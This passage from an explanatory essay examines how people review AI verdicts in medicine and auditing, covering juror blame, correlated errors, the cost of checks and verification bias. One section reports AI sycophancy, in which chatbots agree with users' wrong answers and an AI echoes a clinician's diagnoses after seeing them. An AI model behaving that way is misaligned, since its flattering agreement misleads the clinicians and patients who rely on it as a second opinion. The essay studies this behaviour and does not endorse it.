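| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Sharing the mistake with an AI gave the radiologist little protection, whereas being contradicted by a correct AI did a lot of damage.

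The 33% is harder to explain. Bernstein suggests that people sympathise more with radiologists once they learn that AI makes mistakes. This makes sense when the radiologist contradicted the AI, because the AI might well have been wrong. It makes less sense when both missed the bleed, because knowing that the AI makes mistakes should make relying on it look less excusable. Perhaps participants took a low error rate to mean that the bleed was hard to see, or that it was reasonable to trust the all-clear. If the second explanation is right, publishing a low error rate would weaken the legal reason to check an all-clear.

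The same group then varied how the radiologist had read the scan. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read one of two versions of a case in which a radiologist dismissed an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. The radiologist's error and the harm to the patient were the same in both. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result in view, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again with it, 74 of 140 (53%) did. The difference is 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33).

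So jurors may give credit for visible effort, unlike the supervisors who marked auditors down for a search that found nothing. But the study doesn't show whether jurors valued the second look itself or the fact that the radiologist formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that two readings brought blame back to about the level found without AI, and that nobody knows whether they would help when the AI misses the abnormality too. There is therefore no evidence yet that a jury would give a radiologist credit for rereading a scan on which she and the AI agreed.

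Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, thinks current incentives push radiologists to go along with AI. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Patients then experience anxiety and undergo unnecessary tests.

### The same treatment, with and without the AI's support

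Experiments on cancer treatment show how agreeing with an AI affects people's judgment of a physician when the treatment itself is the same. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave American adults one of four stories about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as high, and the physician either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every story. Participants rated how reasonable the physician's decision was from 1 to 7. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where court-appointed experts carry great weight in such cases.

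The table rearranges their averages by the dose the patient received.

| Participants | Standard dose: AI agreed / disagreed | Non-standard dose: AI agreed / disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 / 4.55 | 5.09 / 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 / 5.03 | 5.16 / 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 / 4.94 | 4.80 / 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 / 5.79 | 6.07 / 5.31 |

The 2020 sample rated a decision 1.22 points more reasonable when the AI agreed with it, whichever dose the physician gave. Choosing the standard dose added only 0.68 points. By 2023 the effect of agreement among Americans had shrunk to 0.42 points, perhaps because AI had become more familiar, though differences between the samples may also have contributed. The effect was smaller still among German adults. German physicians also rated decisions as more reasonable when the AI agreed, but there were only 248 of them, and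 their difference for the standard dose could easily be due to chance.

The stories differed only in the AI's advice and the physician's decision, so they show that agreement can make a decision look reasonable even when jurors don't know whether the physician checked the advice. A physician who studied the evidence for an hour before accepting the advice would presumably get the same credit as one who accepted it at a glance, unless jurors were told about the difference.

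Using AI can increase or reduce how much jurors blame auditors. Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020) studied lawsuits involving data-analysis tools that flag many unusual items, of which auditors follow up only some. Jurors saw more negligence when an AI had chosen the items than when people on the audit team had. But Libby and Witz (2024), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the effect of independence conflicts on audit firm liability?*, found that AI could soften jurors' reaction to an auditor who appeared too close to the client. Jurors may assume that software has no interest in pleasing a client, even though the auditor still decides what to do with its output.

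All these jurors were study participants responding to short written cases. Real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and deliberate together, and most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. Expected verdicts can still influence settlements, and fear of those verdicts can influence how radiologists work.

### Which checks pay

The outcome effect can discourage an auditor from making checks that investors would want. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she gains ten points of goodwill for finding a misstatement and loses one for a fruitless check. On average, she gains from checking only if the chance of finding a misstatement is above 1 in 11. If a missed misstatement costs investors 100 times as much as a check, they would want her to check whenever the chance is above 1 in 100. So if 3% of the estimates that an AI supports are materially wrong, investors would want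 all of them checked, but she would lose goodwill on average by checking any of them.

A radiologist's legal incentives are less lopsided than the 75% and 50% suggest, because half the jurors blamed her even when the AI had also missed the bleed. She still has good reason to avoid a shared mistake. Suppose a second look would find an overlooked bleed in 1 of 5 scans that the AI flags and 1 of 200 that it clears. If the jurors' percentages were her chances of losing a lawsuit, a second look at a flagged scan would reduce her legal risk 60 times as much as a second look at a cleared one. Overlooked bleeds being more common among flagged scans accounts for a factor of 40, and jurors' harsher view of someone who contradicted the AI for only 1.5.

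The jurors' attitude influences her more once she has taken that second look and still thinks the flag is wrong. If she overrules it, three quarters of the jurors may side against her if she is wrong, but she gets no credit in court if she is right, because the patient avoids needless treatment and no one sues. Ordering another test protects her either way. An auditor who doubts an AI's warning about a client faces the opposite pressure. Dropping the warning pleases the client and saves hours, while pursuing it is likely to earn the auditor credit only if it uncovers a misstatement.

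## When agreement is a good reason to check less

An auditor who checks confirmed figures lightly may be responding to what her supervisor rewards, but she may also be using her time well. If a competent AI reaches the same answer she did, that answer is more likely to be right, and she can use the hour she saves to check an estimate that is more likely to be wrong. Whether she checks too little depends on how often the answers they agree on are wrong, how long another check would take, and what it would find.

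### How often agreement is wrong

Suppose a reviewer is right on 85% of yes-or-no cases and an AI is right on 90%. Suppose their errors are also independent, so the AI is no more likely to fail on the cases she gets wrong than on the rest. They are both right on 76.5% of cases (0.85 × 0.90) and both wrong on 1.5% (0.15 × 0.10). With only two possible answers, two wrong answers always match, so she and the AI agree on 78% of cases. When they agree, they are wrong 1.9% of the time (1.5 / 78).

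Working alone, she would be wrong 15% of the time. When the AI contradicts her, her answer is wrong 61% of the time (13.5 of 22 cases). A contradicted answer is about 32 times as likely to be wrong as a confirmed one, so a reviewer who gave both kinds of answer the same attention would waste much of it.

Agreement is even more reassuring when there are more possible wrong answers. If there are three possible diagnoses and mistakes are split evenly between the two wrong ones, she and the AI will disagree in half the cases where both are wrong. When they agree, they will then be wrong only about 1% of the time.

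All of this assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the AI's, which is often a poor assumption. A blurred scan is hard for both of them, and an AI that learned from radiologists' past reports may overlook the same things radiologists do. Suppose the reviewer and the AI are as accurate as before, but their errors are correlated and they are wrong together on 6% of cases.

| Per 100 yes-or-no cases | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
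|---|---|---|
| Both right | 76.5 | 81 |
| Only the reviewer wrong | 13.5 | 9 |
| Only the AI wrong | 8.5 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 1.5 | 6 |
| Share of agreements that are wrong | 1.9% | 6.9% |
| Share of the AI's errors that agreement conceals | 15% | 60% |

If *h* is the person's accuracy, *a* is the AI's accuracy, and *w* is the share of cases on which both are wrong, the share of agreements that are wrong is *w* ÷ (*h* + *a* − 1 + 2*w*).

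Agreement is still some evidence that a verdict is right when the reviewer and the AI tend to make the same errors. Even if she shared all 10 of the AI's errors, they would be wrong in 10 of the 95 cases where they agreed, or 10.5%, which is better than her 15% error rate alone. But correlated errors are much worse for a hospital that employs her to catch the AI's mistakes. If she shares 6 of the AI's 10 errors, disagreement exposes only the other 4. The hospital might not notice, because she and the AI also agree more often than they would if their errors were independent (87% of cases instead of 78%), which could look like a sign that both are doing well.

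### How far people and AI share their errors

The 6% in the example corresponds to a correlation of 0.42 between the reviewer's errors and the AI's, where 0 means independent errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a similar correlation of 0.41 between human and AI errors in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, in tasks such as checking facts and spotting deceptive answers or unsafe plans. They took the most common answer of three people as the human verdict and compared it with the answers of two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini.

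The human verdict was right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. Both were wrong on about 22%, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. If every item had been a yes-or-no question, they would have been wrong about 31% of the time when they agreed. The real figure is probably lower, because some tasks allowed more than two answers. The researchers chose tasks that AI models found hard, so these error rates are weak evidence of how often a good system errs on routine work.

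The errors of the two AI models had a higher correlation, 0.60. If an organisation replaces its human reviewer with a second AI, agreement may therefore be weaker evidence that a verdict is right, even if the second AI is as accurate as the person.

It is also hard to make an AI's errors more independent of people's by asking. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people and language models tend to make similar errors in forecasting too, especially on a set of questions called ForecastBench. The researchers tried telling the model to argue against the human reasoning, to correct for human errors, or to rely on different information. The errors stayed positively correlated in every case but one.

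### What a check is worth

A check is worth making when the chance of an error, multiplied by the chance that the check finds it and by the harm the error would do, outweighs the effort of checking. Suppose a mistake is 50 times as bad as having to take a second look, and a second look finds half of all mistakes. Then a second look is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 4%. The reviewer in the example should let a confirmed answer stand if errors are independent, since its chance of being wrong is then 1.9%, but check it if they are correlated, since the chance is then 6.9%. If she wrongly assumes independence, she will skip checks that are worth making.

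The chance that a check will find the error matters just as much. The dermatologists in Maron and colleagues' experiment changed only about 1% of the errors they shared with the AI. If a second look at the same image really succeeds that rarely, it isn't worth much even when an error is fairly likely. But the confirmed answer is still just as likely to be wrong, so this is a reason to use a different kind of check, such as a biopsy or the opinion of a colleague who has seen neither answer.

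A check is also worthless if nothing it could reveal would change the decision. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, used an experiment with 227 radiologists to work out which chest X-rays a person should read at all. They assumed that a radiologist costs $10 per patient and that the AI is free. Even with a radiologist who combined her own reading with the AI's perfectly, and even if each missed finding cost $10,000, the best policy left 21% of cases to the AI alone. On those cases, she would have reached the same decision as the AI anyway. (The calculation is for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. The researchers judged accuracy against the pooled opinion of five specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.)

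### A screening example

The same rule justifies checking flags much more than all-clears when the condition is rare. Suppose 0.6% of people screened have cancer, and the AI flags 90% of those with cancer and clears 90% of those without. Among 100,000 people, the results are as follows.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Share of verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 540 | 9,940 | 95% |
| All-clear | 60 | 89,460 | 0.07% |

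A flag is about 1,400 times as likely to be wrong as an all-clear. If both checks take the same effort and are equally good at finding errors, checking an all-clear is worth as much as checking a flag only if a missed cancer is about 1,400 times as bad as a false alarm. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment made treatment decisions that implied a missed finding was typically about twice as bad as a false alarm. They were looking for common chest problems, and the ratio for cancer is presumably much higher, but 1,400 would be a very high ratio.

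This comparison shows which verdicts to check first, but not whether all-clears are worth checking at all. About one all-clear in 1,500 misses a cancer. If a second look costs $10 and finds half of those cancers, a health service would pay about $30,000 for each one it found, which it might well consider worthwhile. To make this calculation, it would also need to know the AI's miss rate, which it can learn only by checking a sample of the all-clears.

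The 0.07% also applies only if nobody knows anything else about the patient. Suppose a radiologist sees something on the scan and puts the chance of cancer at 20%, and then the AI gives an all-clear. If the AI's errors are unrelated to what made her suspicious, the chance of cancer falls to 2.7%, which is still about 40 times the risk after an ordinary all-clear. She has good reason to spend little time checking an all-clear she expected and much more checking one that contradicts her.

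### How radiologists combine the AI's reading with their own

These calculations show how much less a reviewer should check, but real reviewers have to judge how much agreement is worth without them. A natural mistake is to treat an AI that looked at the same evidence as an independent source. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calculates how much error this mistake, known as *correlation neglect*, adds. The person double-counts the evidence she shares with the AI, and her expected error grows with the amount of overlap. If there is no overlap, treating the two as independent is correct.

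Agarwal and colleagues found signs of this mistake among radiologists. Some of them judged the same X-rays with and without the AI's estimated probability that a condition was present, usually at least two weeks apart. The researchers then estimated how much weight the radiologists gave their own reading and the AI's estimate. Someone who combined the two perfectly would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave their own reading 0.88 and the AI's estimate only 0.26, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of them.

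In the model that best fitted the participants' answers, they treated the AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own. The two readings were in fact highly correlated, as expected when both come from the same X-ray.

A radiologist who ignores the overlap can even change her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose she sees a faint shadow and the AI reports a 30% chance of disease. If the disease is uncommon, 30% seems high, so she raises her estimate. But she has already taken the shadow into account. Given a shadow like that, she might have expected the AI to report more than 30%, in which case she should lower her estimate. When the AI gave probabilities between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, while a perfect reasoner would have lowered them. The AI made them more accurate when it was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when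 it was unsure, and their average accuracy didn't improve.

Radiologists won't necessarily check too little after agreement, because their two mistakes have opposite effects. They treat the AI as independent, which makes its agreement seem too reassuring, but they also give it too little weight, which makes the agreement seem less reassuring than it is. With the weights of 0.88 and 0.26, the reviewer in the earlier example would put the chance of error after agreement at about 11%. The true figure is 1.9% if errors are independent and 6.9% if they are correlated, so she would check confirmed answers more than she needed to. The weights come from a different task, so the 11% is only an illustration. Still, the radiologists took about 4% longer with the AI than without it, which doesn't suggest that they generally became less careful.

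### How Danish physicians weigh positive and negative results

*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) tested how physicians weigh an AI's result when they know how accurate it is. The researchers gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the chance of infection, saw a test result, and estimated it again. Some were shown a result from an AI tool, and others a result from a urine dipstick, a test they use all the time. Both groups were told that their test detects 80% of infections and clears 60% of patients without one.

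With these figures, a negative result is more informative than a positive one, because it cuts the odds of infection to a third, while a positive result only doubles them. The table applies both results to a patient who starts with a 50% chance of infection. The last two columns use the weights that Huang and colleagues estimated from the physicians' answers.

| Result | Correct estimate | Physicians' estimate, dipstick | Physicians' estimate, AI |
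|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

The physicians used the dipstick almost perfectly. They gave the AI's flags nearly the weight they deserved (0.87) but gave its all-clears only about half (0.55). This was partly because about a third of the physicians more or less ignored the AI, but those who used it also gave its all-clears too little weight.

Physicians who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to drop the prescription after a negative AI result than after an equally informative negative dipstick test. So they were not too easily reassured by the AI, and their patients may have received needless antibiotics as a result.

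Huang and colleagues think the physicians had learned in training that this dipstick is better at ruling infections out than at confirming them, but had no such rule for the AI. They doubt that fear of missing an infection explains the result, because the physicians' beliefs moved by about the same amount after positive and negative AI results. To them, this suggests that physicians thought the two were equally informative. This isn't conclusive, because a physician who knew that the negative result was stronger evidence, but discounted it to be safe, could end up with much the same estimate.

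The second part of the experiment is more relevant to agreement, because each physician saw an AI result and a dipstick result that always agreed. The researchers told some physicians that the AI had already used the dipstick result, and others that it hadn't. If the AI has already used it, the dipstick result adds little or no new information, so the first group should have changed their estimates by about 7 percentage points less than the others. But the two groups changed their estimates by almost the same amount, even though a reminder of the overlap appeared on every decision screen.

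This affected treatment too. Physicians prescribed antibiotics to low-risk patients almost twice as often after a positive AI result and a redundant positive dipstick as after an equally accurate AI result alone. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because they always saw the combined results later in the survey and few prescribed for these patients to begin with. Both sources were also tests, and a physician may be more aware of overlap when one source is her own judgment, though the radiologists apparently weren't.

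The physicians answered a survey about a hypothetical tool and got no feedback. With experience of a real tool, they might learn how much to trust its negative results. Learning to discount redundant agreement is probably harder, because a physician would have to notice that two matching results are wrong more often than she expected.

### An AI that has seen the reviewer's answer

The errors in these examples overlap because the reviewer and the AI work from similar evidence. Agreement can be even weaker evidence that the reviewer is right if the AI knows what she thinks. An AI that just repeated her answer would always agree with her, and her chance of error would stay at 15%.

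Chatbots don't go that far, but they do tend to agree with what users seem to believe, even when it is wrong. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. One likely cause is that developers train chatbots to produce answers that people rate highly, and people often rate agreement highly. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite tests of seven model families by Wang and colleagues (2025). When a user stated a wrong answer as an opinion, the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

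Suppose the AI in the earlier example agreed with 63.7% of the reviewer's wrong answers and with all of her right ones. When it agreed with her, both would be wrong about 10% of the time instead of 1.9%. But if it contradicted her, she should take that very seriously.

A trial with doctors suggests that an AI is more likely to repeat people's answers if it sees them before giving its own. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases with a system built on GPT-4, an older model. Some entered their own three diagnoses along with the case and then got the AI's opinion, while others let the AI analyse the case first. The researchers later compared the clinician's list of diagnoses with the AI's in 58 of the cases. The AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had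 seen them, and in 3% when it hadn't. The clinician's answers sometimes influenced the AI even when it was told to disregard them.

The sample is small, and the researchers decided on this comparison after the trial. The 3% is also surprisingly low, since those clinicians could read the AI's list before writing their own. The AI still helped in both arrangements, with average scores of 82% when the clinician went first and 85% when the AI did, compared with 75% without it. An AI that has seen the clinician's answer can therefore be useful for ideas, but a clinician who finds her own diagnoses on its list shouldn't count that as a second opinion.

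Sycophancy can also mislead a reviewer when everything the AI tells her is true. Batista and Griffiths show this with a puzzle in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule. The rule was "three even numbers", but many people would guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". If the AI then offers 8-10-12 as another example, that fits both the rule and the wrong guess. Someone who thinks the AI picked the example without regard to her guess will reasonably become more confident in it. She could see any number of such examples without getting closer to the answer. Her mistaken belief about how the AI chose its examples is enough to cause this, even if she has no confirmation bias.

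In the experiment, 557 people guessed in each of three rounds and received a new example from GPT-5.1 after each of the first two.

| How the AI chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |

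Without special instructions, the chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. People did best when the examples had nothing to do with their guesses, better even than when the AI tried to contradict them. This suggests that a reviewer may get more help from an AI that doesn't know her opinion than from one told to argue against it. The result is less certain, though, because more of those given unrelated examples dropped out before the final rating (16%, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the AI confirmed). The task was also a number puzzle, with little at stake. Still, a doctor who asks a chatbot about her suspected diagnosis could have the same problem if it lists only the symptoms that fit, because she may feel that she has checked the diagnosis when she has only collected more support for it.

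A reviewer's answer may also depend on the AI's if she sees its suggestions before making up her mind. In one part of their study, Shi and colleagues showed people up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without identifying its top choice. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, the human verdict was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% when people worked without help. The researchers didn't design this as a randomised comparison, so the suggestions may not account for the whole drop. If they account for much of it, agreement between the AI and a reviewer is better evidence when she chose her answer before seeing any of the AI's suggestions.

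## How unequal checking hides its own errors

A hospital can safely check its AI's all-clears less often only if few of them are wrong. But the less its radiologists check them, the fewer mistakes they find, so anyone reading the hospital's records could conclude that the AI hardly ever misses anything. Checking some kinds of verdict more often than others distorts the accuracy figures, which statisticians call *verification bias*.

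### An AI that seems to catch 99% of problems

Suppose an AI sorts 1,000 cases, 100 of which contain a real problem. It flags 80 of the problems, misses 20 and raises 90 false alarms, which makes 170 flags and 830 all-clears. Reviewers check every flag and a random 5% of the all-clears (about 42 cases), and a check always reveals the truth. On average, they find one of the 20 misses.

| | All cases | Checked cases only | Each checked all-clear counted 20 times |
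|---|---|---|---|
| Problems flagged | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Problems missed | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| False alarms | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Correct all-clears | 810 | 40.5 | 810 |
| Share of problems caught (*sensitivity*) | 80% | 99% | 80% |
| Share of problem-free cases cleared (*specificity*) | 90% | 31% | 90% |

Judged by the checked cases alone, the AI almost never misses a problem but raises false alarms constantly. Neither is true.

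The last column uses a correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983. It assumes that the unchecked all-clears are wrong as often as the checked ones. One error in 41.5 checks is a rate of 2.4%, which implies 20 misses among all 830 all-clears. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which the correction lowers the share of cancers a scan appears to catch from 91%, counting only patients who had a biopsy, to 57%.

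The correction works only if nothing but the verdict affects which cases get checked. Suppose a reviewer instead picks the 42 all-clears that worry her most and finds 5 misses. Multiplying by 20 would give 100 misses, and the AI would seem to catch only 44% of problems. She should still check those cases for the patients' sake, but the hospital needs a separate random sample to estimate the AI's accuracy.

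Checking only disagreements causes a similar problem. In the earlier example with correlated errors, the reviewer was right on 85 of 100 cases and the AI on 90, and they shared 6 errors. If she investigates only the 13 disagreements and counts every agreement as correct, she seems to be 91% accurate and the AI 96%. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, tells manufacturers not to calculate accuracy this way. It knows of no valid way to estimate accuracy by rechecking only the disagreements, and asks them to check at least some of the cases where two tests agree, since both may be wrong.

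Studies of medical AI often have this weakness. In research on thyroid lumps, laboratories can usually confirm the diagnosis only for lumps that surgeons removed. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a 2026 review, found that this was the most frequent source of bias and judged the AI results likely to be optimistic. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) pooled 13 studies covering about a million examinations and found that screening with AI detected about as many cancers as conventional double reading. But a detection rate counts only the cancers that screening found, so it can't show how many screening missed.

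Researchers can't always avoid the problem, because the definitive test may be invasive. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the reference test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. Waiting is a reasonable substitute when a missed illness eventually becomes apparent, as cancer usually does, but the answer may come years after the hospital has decided how much to trust the AI.

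### When the correction rests on one case

The correction restored the true 80% because the reviewers found exactly one miss. They could easily have found none or two.

| Misses found in the 5% sample | Chance of this result | Corrected share of problems caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 100% |
| 1 | 38% | 80% |
| 2 | 19% | 67% |
| 3 | 6% | 57% |

More than a third of the time, the hospital would conclude that its AI misses nothing. Even if the reviewers find one miss, the 95% confidence interval for the share of problems caught runs from about 43% to 99%. The corrected figure is right on average, but a single sample of this size can't rule out the misleading 99%.

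Cronin and Vickers found the same fragility in published research. A study of self-collected swabs for detecting cervical cancer reported that the test caught 100% of cases after correction. Only 122 of the 435 participants had the definitive examination, and it found no cancers that the swab had missed. Cronin and Vickers calculated that one missed case would have lowered the 100% to 70%. In a much larger study of heart scans, the definitive test found 32 missed cases, and the corrected figure was 65%. With 25 missed cases it would have been 68%, and with 40 it would have been 62%. The number of misses found matters more than the number of people in the study. In their simulations, a screening study of 5,000 people in which only 10% were verified was about as precise as a fully verified study of 100.

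### How many all-clears to check

Reviewers who find no errors can still put a limit on how common errors are. If 1% of all-clears were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random checks would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So after 300 checks without an error, a hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. The *rule of three* gives this upper limit as 3 divided by the number of checks, so 3,000 checks with no errors would lower it to 0.1%.

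When the problem is rare, 300 checks are far too few, because a 1% limit on wrong all-clears can still allow the AI to miss more cases than it finds. In the screening example from the previous section, the AI flagged 540 cancers and gave about 89,500 all-clears. If 1% of those all-clears were wrong, it would have missed about 895 cancers.

The rule also assumes that a check would reveal every error. If reviewers notice only half of the errors, 300 checks that find none put the limit at about 2%.

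If 2.4% of all-clears are wrong, as in the example where 20 of 830 were, 300 checks will almost certainly find some errors. Reviewers would find about 7 of the 20 on average, and the corrected share of problems caught would usually fall between 72% and 91%, which is far more useful than the result from 42 checks. The hospital could reach 300 checks by continuing to check 5% of all-clears and combining the results. This would take about 7,200 cases, and would work only if neither the AI nor the mix of patients changed much in that time.

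These samples matter most where no person reads the all-clears. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a 2026 article on proposals for the United Kingdom, cites studies in which AI tools set up for this purpose caught more than 99% of abnormal X-rays. A hospital using such a tool would learn whether that figure held for its own patients only from later diagnoses or by having someone read a sample of the all-clears.

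### What reviewers learn from the errors they see

A reviewer's impression of an AI can go wrong in much the same way as a hospital's statistics. In the example with 1,000 cases, she sees 90 false alarms among 170 flags, so she is right to think that more than half the flags are false. She checks only 42 of the 830 all-clears and finds one error. If she judged the all-clears by those 42 alone, she would be roughly right about their error rate. But if she assumes that the other 788 were correct, she will remember one error in 830, and the rate will seem to be a twentieth of what it is.

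People seem to fill in missing outcomes with what they already believed. *Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, 2007) tested this by asking people to predict which companies would make a profit. As *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) recounts, half of the 64 participants learned how every company had done, while the others learned the outcome only for companies they had selected. Half the companies were profitable. In a final test without feedback, the first group selected 52% of companies and the second 33%.

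Elwin and colleagues explain the difference by supposing that people in the second group counted every company they had rejected as unprofitable, and so thought profitable companies were rarer than they were. Ghaffarzadegan's computer model shows how this could make people steadily more cautious. In the model, a person becomes stricter after selecting a bad company and more lenient after learning that she rejected a good one. If she never hears about the good companies she rejected, and assumes there were none, she only becomes stricter. The model can reproduce the 33%, but it can do so with many different settings, so the match is weak evidence that people learn this way.

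A reviewer of AI verdicts might similarly dismiss more and more flags, because she keeps seeing false alarms and never hears about the problems she let through. However, nobody in these experiments worked with an AI, and the harm was smaller than one might expect. Elwin and colleagues found that selective feedback didn't impair performance, although the group who received it had twice as many practice rounds (240 instead of 120).

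Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012), in *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, found that people did best with full feedback, but the difference was small after 300 rounds. People who got feedback only after saying yes generally said yes less often than those with full feedback. When only 20% of cases were positive, they ended up saying yes about as often, but took longer to reach that rate. That condition is the closest to medical screening, so the result is evidence that selective feedback doesn't always make reviewers dismiss too many flags.

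But errors that do little harm in a laboratory task can do serious harm in a hospital. Someone who selects only 33 of 100 companies when 50 are profitable must pass over at least 17 good ones. She may make up for those misses by avoiding bad companies, if the two mistakes are equally bad. A radiologist who misses cancers doesn't make up for them by ordering fewer needless scans, because a missed cancer is worse than a needless scan.

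A reviewer who investigates only when the AI contradicts her may also become too sure of herself. In the example with correlated errors, she discovers 4 of the AI's 10 errors, and she was right in all 4 cases. She could easily come to believe that she would notice if the AI were wrong, because her own judgment led her to every AI error she knows about. The other 6 errors would correct this belief, but she doesn't discover them because she made the same errors herself.

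She could find some of these errors by occasionally checking a verdict she trusts, but people may be reluctant to test a belief that seems to protect them from harm. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) had people draw balls from two bags with identical contents, after early draws designed to make one bag look better. People showed no lasting preference for that bag when the draws could win money, but the false impression persisted in a separate experiment where the draws could lose money. Drawing balls from a bag is very different from reading scans, but reviewers do work mostly to prevent losses.

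### When the AI's verdict comes first

An AI's verdict can give a reviewer an opinion she didn't already have, and that opinion can affect how she reads later evidence. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 105 and 118 physicians, who treated fictitious patients for an invented disease.

Each physician saw 60 patients. An AI had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. In fact, both groups responded identically to the drug. It worked moderately well in the first experiment and did nothing in the second. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

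| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Share given the drug, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 78% |
| Share given the drug, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Physicians gave the drug more often to patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive, and after seeing all 60 outcomes they still rated it more effective for those patients.

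In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the false label look true. Because they treated more of the "high sensitivity" patients, about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. A physician who looked only at which group did better would have concluded that the AI was right. To discover the mistake, she had to compare the treated patients in each group, who recovered equally often.

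This can't explain the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered whatever the physicians did. Physicians in the "high sensitivity" group saw about twice as many treated patients recover only because they treated about twice as many. Physicians also had plenty of evidence that the drug was useless. In the "low sensitivity" group, the average physician left 19 of 30 patients untreated, and about 13 of those recovered anyway. Physicians who gave the drug more often tended to rate it higher. Treating more patients may have created an illusion that the drug worked, or physicians who already believed in it may have used it more.

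Some of the error may come from the rating scale. The researchers defined effectiveness as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it. In both experiments, the physicians' ratings for "high sensitivity" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. If the physicians were reporting that percentage, they neglected the untreated patients but remembered the treated ones quite well. That wouldn't explain why their ratings for the other group were lower.

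Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians may have been sensible to defer to a system they assumed someone had validated. Each physician also had only fairly weak evidence against the label. In the first experiment, each treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With such small numbers, chance alone could easily produce a 15-point difference in recovery, so they had little reason to abandon a classification they trusted. The second experiment gave them much better reason to doubt the drug, because when 70% of patients recover untreated, no drug can raise the recovery rate by more than 30 points.

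No comparison group received classifications from a human expert, so the experiments can't show that physicians trusted the classification because it came from an AI. The same researchers had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public who weren't told that the classification came from an AI. The physicians also learned what happened to every patient, including those they left untreated, an advantage that reviewers often lack.

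## Rules that reopen a case only when human and AI disagree

Some researchers propose a *disagreement rule*, under which a case closes when the human and the AI agree and goes for further review when they differ. Reviewers who look harder at verdicts that contradict their own already do this informally. A hospital with such a rule saves much of the cost of a second reader, but nobody looks for the mistakes its physicians share with the AI.

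### A second physician only for disputes

The best-known version of such a rule comes from medical ethics. In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) asked whether an AI could replace the colleague who gives a second opinion. They are more concerned with who is responsible for the diagnosis than with how often the AI is right.

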